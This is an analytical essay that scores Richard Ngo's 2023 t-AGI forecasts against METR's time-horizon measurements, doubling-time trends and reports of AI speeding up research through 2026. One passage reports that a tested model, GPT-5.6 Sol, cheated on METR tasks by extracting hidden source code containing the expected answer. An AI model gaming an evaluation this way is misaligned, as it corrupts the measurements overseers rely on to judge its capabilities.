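Ngo has four likely hits, one miss and five unsettled predictions, so his final count could be anywhere from four to nine. To get more than five right, he would need at least two of the unsettled predictions to come true. The result is consistent with good calibration but is weak evidence of it. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave ten independent predictions 60% each would get four or fewer right about 17% of the time. The outcomes of Ngo's predictions also depend on a common factor, the overall pace of AI progress, which makes very high and very low scores more likely.

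Several predictions are harder to satisfy than they look because each requires more than one condition to be met. AI has to design, code and distribute an app without human help. The literary prediction covers both short stories and whole books, and the romance prediction sets two thresholds. If a forecaster gives each of two independent conditions a 70% chance, the chance of both is only 49%, so a prediction that requires both should get less than 50%.

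In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor found that most of the forecasts she checked had overestimated progress. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carried a $1 million prize. Taylor noted a selection effect, since people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect fast progress. Ngo's one clear miss was also an overestimate.

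Ngo himself does not appear to have publicly scored the full set of predictions, though he may have commented on individual ones on Twitter (now X), where he first made them.

### What 2026 did to the human advantages

Ngo expected AI to prove at least one new theorem by the end of 2025. Traders in the Manifold market *Neural Nets will generate at least 1 scientific breakthrough or novel theorem* disagreed about what would qualify. Some pointed to a faster sorting method that a neural network had found in 2023 and that programmers already used widely. The market's creator didn't find it impressive enough, and another trader warned that such judgements would let people keep raising the standard. The price was 38% in April 2025.

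By the middle of 2026 nobody needed to argue about sorting methods, because there was news of "dozens of esoteric theorems falling to AI", as Ajeya Cotra put it in *hurtling through 2026* (2026). Cotra, whose estimates of training costs Ngo had cited, had predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. Amid this news she decided that her prediction had failed, but on a closer look she found the case more ambiguous.

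These results are consistent with Ngo's prediction, which was only that humans would still be ahead at the end of 2025. They support Daniel Kokotajlo, who had replied to the post that AI would be able to do whatever remained by the end of 2027, with another year or two for manual labour. AI was proving dozens of new theorems about a year and a half before that deadline. However, Ngo's category was scientific breakthroughs in general, and theorems are only one kind.

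The outcome is less clear for plans that last several days. AI agents were still weak at the end of 2025. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, from Kokotajlo's organization, the AI Futures Project, notes that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent could book a trip but such assistants struggled to find many users. By January 2026, however, many people thought Claude Opus 4.5 was starting to overcome earlier models' weak autonomy, according to 80,000 Hours' *what the hell happened with agi timelines*.

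Success in mathematics is only partial evidence about such plans, because a proof has a fixed goal and can be checked by a computer. Someone who spends a week organizing an event, by contrast, has to deal with suppliers who don't reply and a client who changes the date.

A developer can have a computer check thousands of proofs a day and train a model on the results, but no program can reliably judge whether a novel is good. Progress in mathematics is therefore a poor guide to when AI will match the best novelists. The part about novels may be the hardest part of Kokotajlo's prediction to judge, even after 2027.

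Kokotajlo later became more cautious about a related milestone, the full automation of coding. AI Futures Project gives his median date for it as 2029, two years after the deadline in his reply to Ngo.

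## How t-AGI compares with METR's measured time horizons

Ngo rated the systems of 2023 by judgment alone. METR's time horizon is the closest thing to a measurement of t. It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes humans, that an AI agent can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR described the measure as similar to t-AGI when announcing it in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) credits Ngo with the idea of using human time to put AI abilities in context.

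### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues worked in four steps:

1. They assembled 170 tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take people a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. The longest take up to 30 hours.
2. They paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For 21 tasks, researchers estimated the time instead.
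3. They ran AI agents, meaning models with software that lets them use tools, about eight times on each task.
4. For each agent, they fitted a logistic curve to its successes and failures against the logarithm of human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the formula

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the agent's chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. The fit gives h and β for each agent. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

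Ngo's premise that longer tasks are harder for AI held up well on this suite. The logarithm of the time humans took to complete a task accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success.

The horizon is not how long an agent can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete.

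### How much depends on the success rate

METR first gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. These two points are enough to recover the whole curve. With natural logarithms, the formula rearranges to (t/h)^β = (1 − p)/p. At 80% the right-hand side is 1/4, so β = ln 4 / ln(137/25), or about 0.81. The other lengths follow:

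| Success rate required of GPT-5 | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5 hours |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 29 seconds |

GPT-5's horizon at 20% reliability is about 1,500 times as long as its horizon at 99%. The 99% row is calculated, not measured, though. In a January 2026 note on the limitations of its method, METR estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty.

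A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The choice of reliability level affects the trend much less. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days compared with 207 for 50% horizons. On that trend, models reach a horizon of any given length 14 to 18 months later at 80% reliability than at 50%.

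### Beating experts and passing tests

On METR's pass-or-fail tasks, a 50% success rate is surprisingly close to the bar of beating most experts, though it sounds lower. In the two suites that contain the longer tasks, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts. A task's length, t, is the average time of the successful attempts, so roughly half of those took longer than t. If the experts had to stop at time t, only about a quarter of all attempts would succeed.

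An AI that completes such a task therefore beats most of the experts, and one that completes more than half of tasks of length t meets Ngo's condition for those tasks. METR notes that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, so a quarter may be too low. But even if every failure were excluded, only about half of the remaining attempts would finish in time.

The equivalence doesn't hold for work that has no pass mark. An essay or a business plan can be acceptable but worse than what most experts would write, and Ngo's definition requires the AI's version to be better.

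### Software and everything else

Ngo's scale covers all cognitive work, while METR's main task suite covers little beyond software. When METR applied its method to other fields, horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models were poor at interpreting images. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Real systems thus closely resemble the hypothetical one that can do day-long coding tasks but only ten-second diagram-reading tasks. METR has no single figure that combines their abilities as Ngo's t would.

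Even within software, METR's tasks are unusually tidy. Kwa and colleagues scored them on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or a changing environment, and found that models did worse on messier tasks even after accounting for task length. Models improved about as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones.

The people used for comparison also differ. METR's professionals know their field but have never seen the project, like a new hire or a freelancer. An expert who already knows the project is much faster. On a small set of METR's own software issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models did as well as predicted from the contractors' times, but worse than predicted from the maintainers' times. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. If Ngo's experts include people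 who know the project, METR's figures overstate t considerably.

### Where the scales end

Ngo's scale stops at one year, but METR's has no upper end. In its January 2026 note, METR thought there was a good argument that AGI would have an infinite time horizon, since a system that matches people at everything would not start to fail at any task length.

METR also excludes work that divides easily. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. If Ngo is right that almost every project longer than a year can be divided, METR's rule leaves hardly any tasks longer than a year, and the two scales end at nearly the same length.

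METR's method would have problems well before that. It times only successful attempts, which makes little sense for tasks that most experts never finish. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's last theorem, but that doesn't make it a seven-year task for a typical mathematician. METR also has no tasks in which an agent works with a person over many exchanges, so its results can't show whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do three years of a job alone or only with regular feedback from a manager.

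### The record

METR expanded its suite to 228 tasks in early 2026 and re-estimated many of its results. In the table below, the figures for GPT-4 through Claude Opus 4.5 come from that release, which METR published shortly before correcting a statistical mistake that affected its measurements. The GPT-2 figure comes from Kwa and colleagues, and the Claude Opus 4.6 figure comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), which Cotra wrote after joining METR.

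| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

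METR's later estimate of GPT-5's horizon was 55% higher than its first, though the model had not changed. By May 2026 the suite was running out of hard tasks. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart that month, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Cheating also made time horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

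METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

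The models did much worse on work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while every model from a year earlier had been clearly below it. There were only a few such tasks, so it is hard to predict how fast models will improve at them.

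Because Ngo's definition counts this kind of work too, a system's t could be much lower than its software horizon suggests.

### The shortage of long tasks

The most serious criticism of METR's recent figures is that they depend on very few long tasks. The original suite had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and the enlarged one has 31. The added tasks made the estimates more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

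But METR still estimated most of the human times for long tasks in the enlarged suite. People had completed only five of its 31 long tasks, compared with six of the 14 in the earlier suite. The November 2026 suite contains even longer tasks, and its human times are also mostly estimates.

If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon shifts by that factor but the doubling time doesn't change. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertain human times and failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

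An error confined to the long tasks would distort the trend more, because only recent models can complete them. The horizon doubled about every 5.7 months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about every 3.2 months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6. If METR has overestimated how long the long tasks take people, and Opus 4.6's true horizon is six hours instead of twelve, the recent doubling time becomes 4.4 months and about half of the apparent acceleration disappears.

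ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals, a bias that could make the trend itself wrong. The long-run growth is well established, but its recent acceleration is much less certain.

### Ngo's growth rate and the one-hour forecast

METR's estimates fall on both sides of the growth rate that Ngo guessed in 2023:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold |
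|---|---|---|
| Ngo's guess | 5.4 months | 18 months |
| METR, 2019 to 2025 | 6.8 months | 23 months |
| METR since 2023, original suite | 5.4 months | 18 months |
| METR since 2023, enlarged suite | 4.3 months | 14 months |
| METR since 2024, enlarged suite | 2.9 months | 10 months |
| METR's November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 12 months |

On METR's original task suite, time horizons since 2023 grew at almost exactly the rate Ngo predicted. Later estimates show faster growth, but all fall within his range of 9 to 36 months for a tenfold increase. For a rough guess, this was a very good forecast of progress in software.

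Ngo's starting point was less accurate, at least for software. His forecast of multi-day coherence by about 2029 to 2030 started from one second, while METR's estimate for GPT-4 is 3.5 minutes. Starting from 3.5 minutes would have moved the forecast three and a half years earlier, to 2026. Models began to complete week-long software tasks that year, but completing half the tasks in a test set is less demanding than pursuing any goal coherently for days.

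Ngo also forecast that 1-hour AGIs were a couple of years away. In software, this came true in February 2025, just under two years after his threads, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached a one-hour horizon at 50% reliability. At 80% reliability, models didn't reach one hour until around the end of 2025, when 50% horizons reached four to six hours.

For cognitive work in general, the forecast was probably too early. At METR's ratios, a model with a one-hour horizon on software tasks would have a horizon of only 36 to 90 seconds on visual computer use, and Ngo's own examples of one-hour tasks include online errands. This doesn't refute him by itself, because a 1-hour AGI can fail at nearly half of all tasks and still qualify. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six later models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects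 of its employees. In the forecast's favor, AI reviews of scientific papers already matched those of the best human reviewers in 2025, and a review usually takes more than an hour.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the gap between tests and real work is enormous. Using figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their companies, Naam put 80% horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. Naam also used a separate index of benchmark scores to estimate the same models' horizons on METR's scale, and these were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

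Part of this gap may come from how the tasks were timed. METR found that newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If the companies timed tasks by how long their own employees would take, adjusting for that difference could shrink the gap to between two and eight times, which is still large. The 50% horizons on this work would be between about half an hour and an hour and a half if they are four to six times the 80% horizons, as on METR's suite. On that rough estimate, AI may only now be reaching one hour in everyday work at these companies, more than a year after Ngo expected it.

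### Kokotajlo's acceleration

The growth of METR's time horizons sped up, as Kokotajlo expected. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The enlarged task suite later gave a doubling time of 89 days for the whole period since 2024.

It is less clear that growth has kept speeding up. A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is slightly slower than one of 89 days, although the two figures come from different tasks. A single change to a faster, steady rate fits the record about as well as Kokotajlo's curve does. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the enlarged suite, puts growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold, and predicts that it will slow again. On this account, developers have been rapidly increasing their spending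 on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and they can't keep increasing it that fast once it makes up a large share of their computing budget.

The acceleration may also be narrow. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds it in three measures that concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Kokotajlo's table covered nearly all intellectual tasks and gave 33 minutes for 2026. Naam reports shorter horizons for real work, nine and 16 minutes at 80% reliability, even though Kokotajlo's standard was stricter.

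Kokotajlo said in 2023 that he would watch for automation speeding up AI research, and on this point his case has become stronger. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, calculate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, his group's 2025 scenario of rapid progress. They now all expect that AI will probably be able to replace a company's entire human research staff in 2027, the year for which Kokotajlo's 2023 table had no limit.
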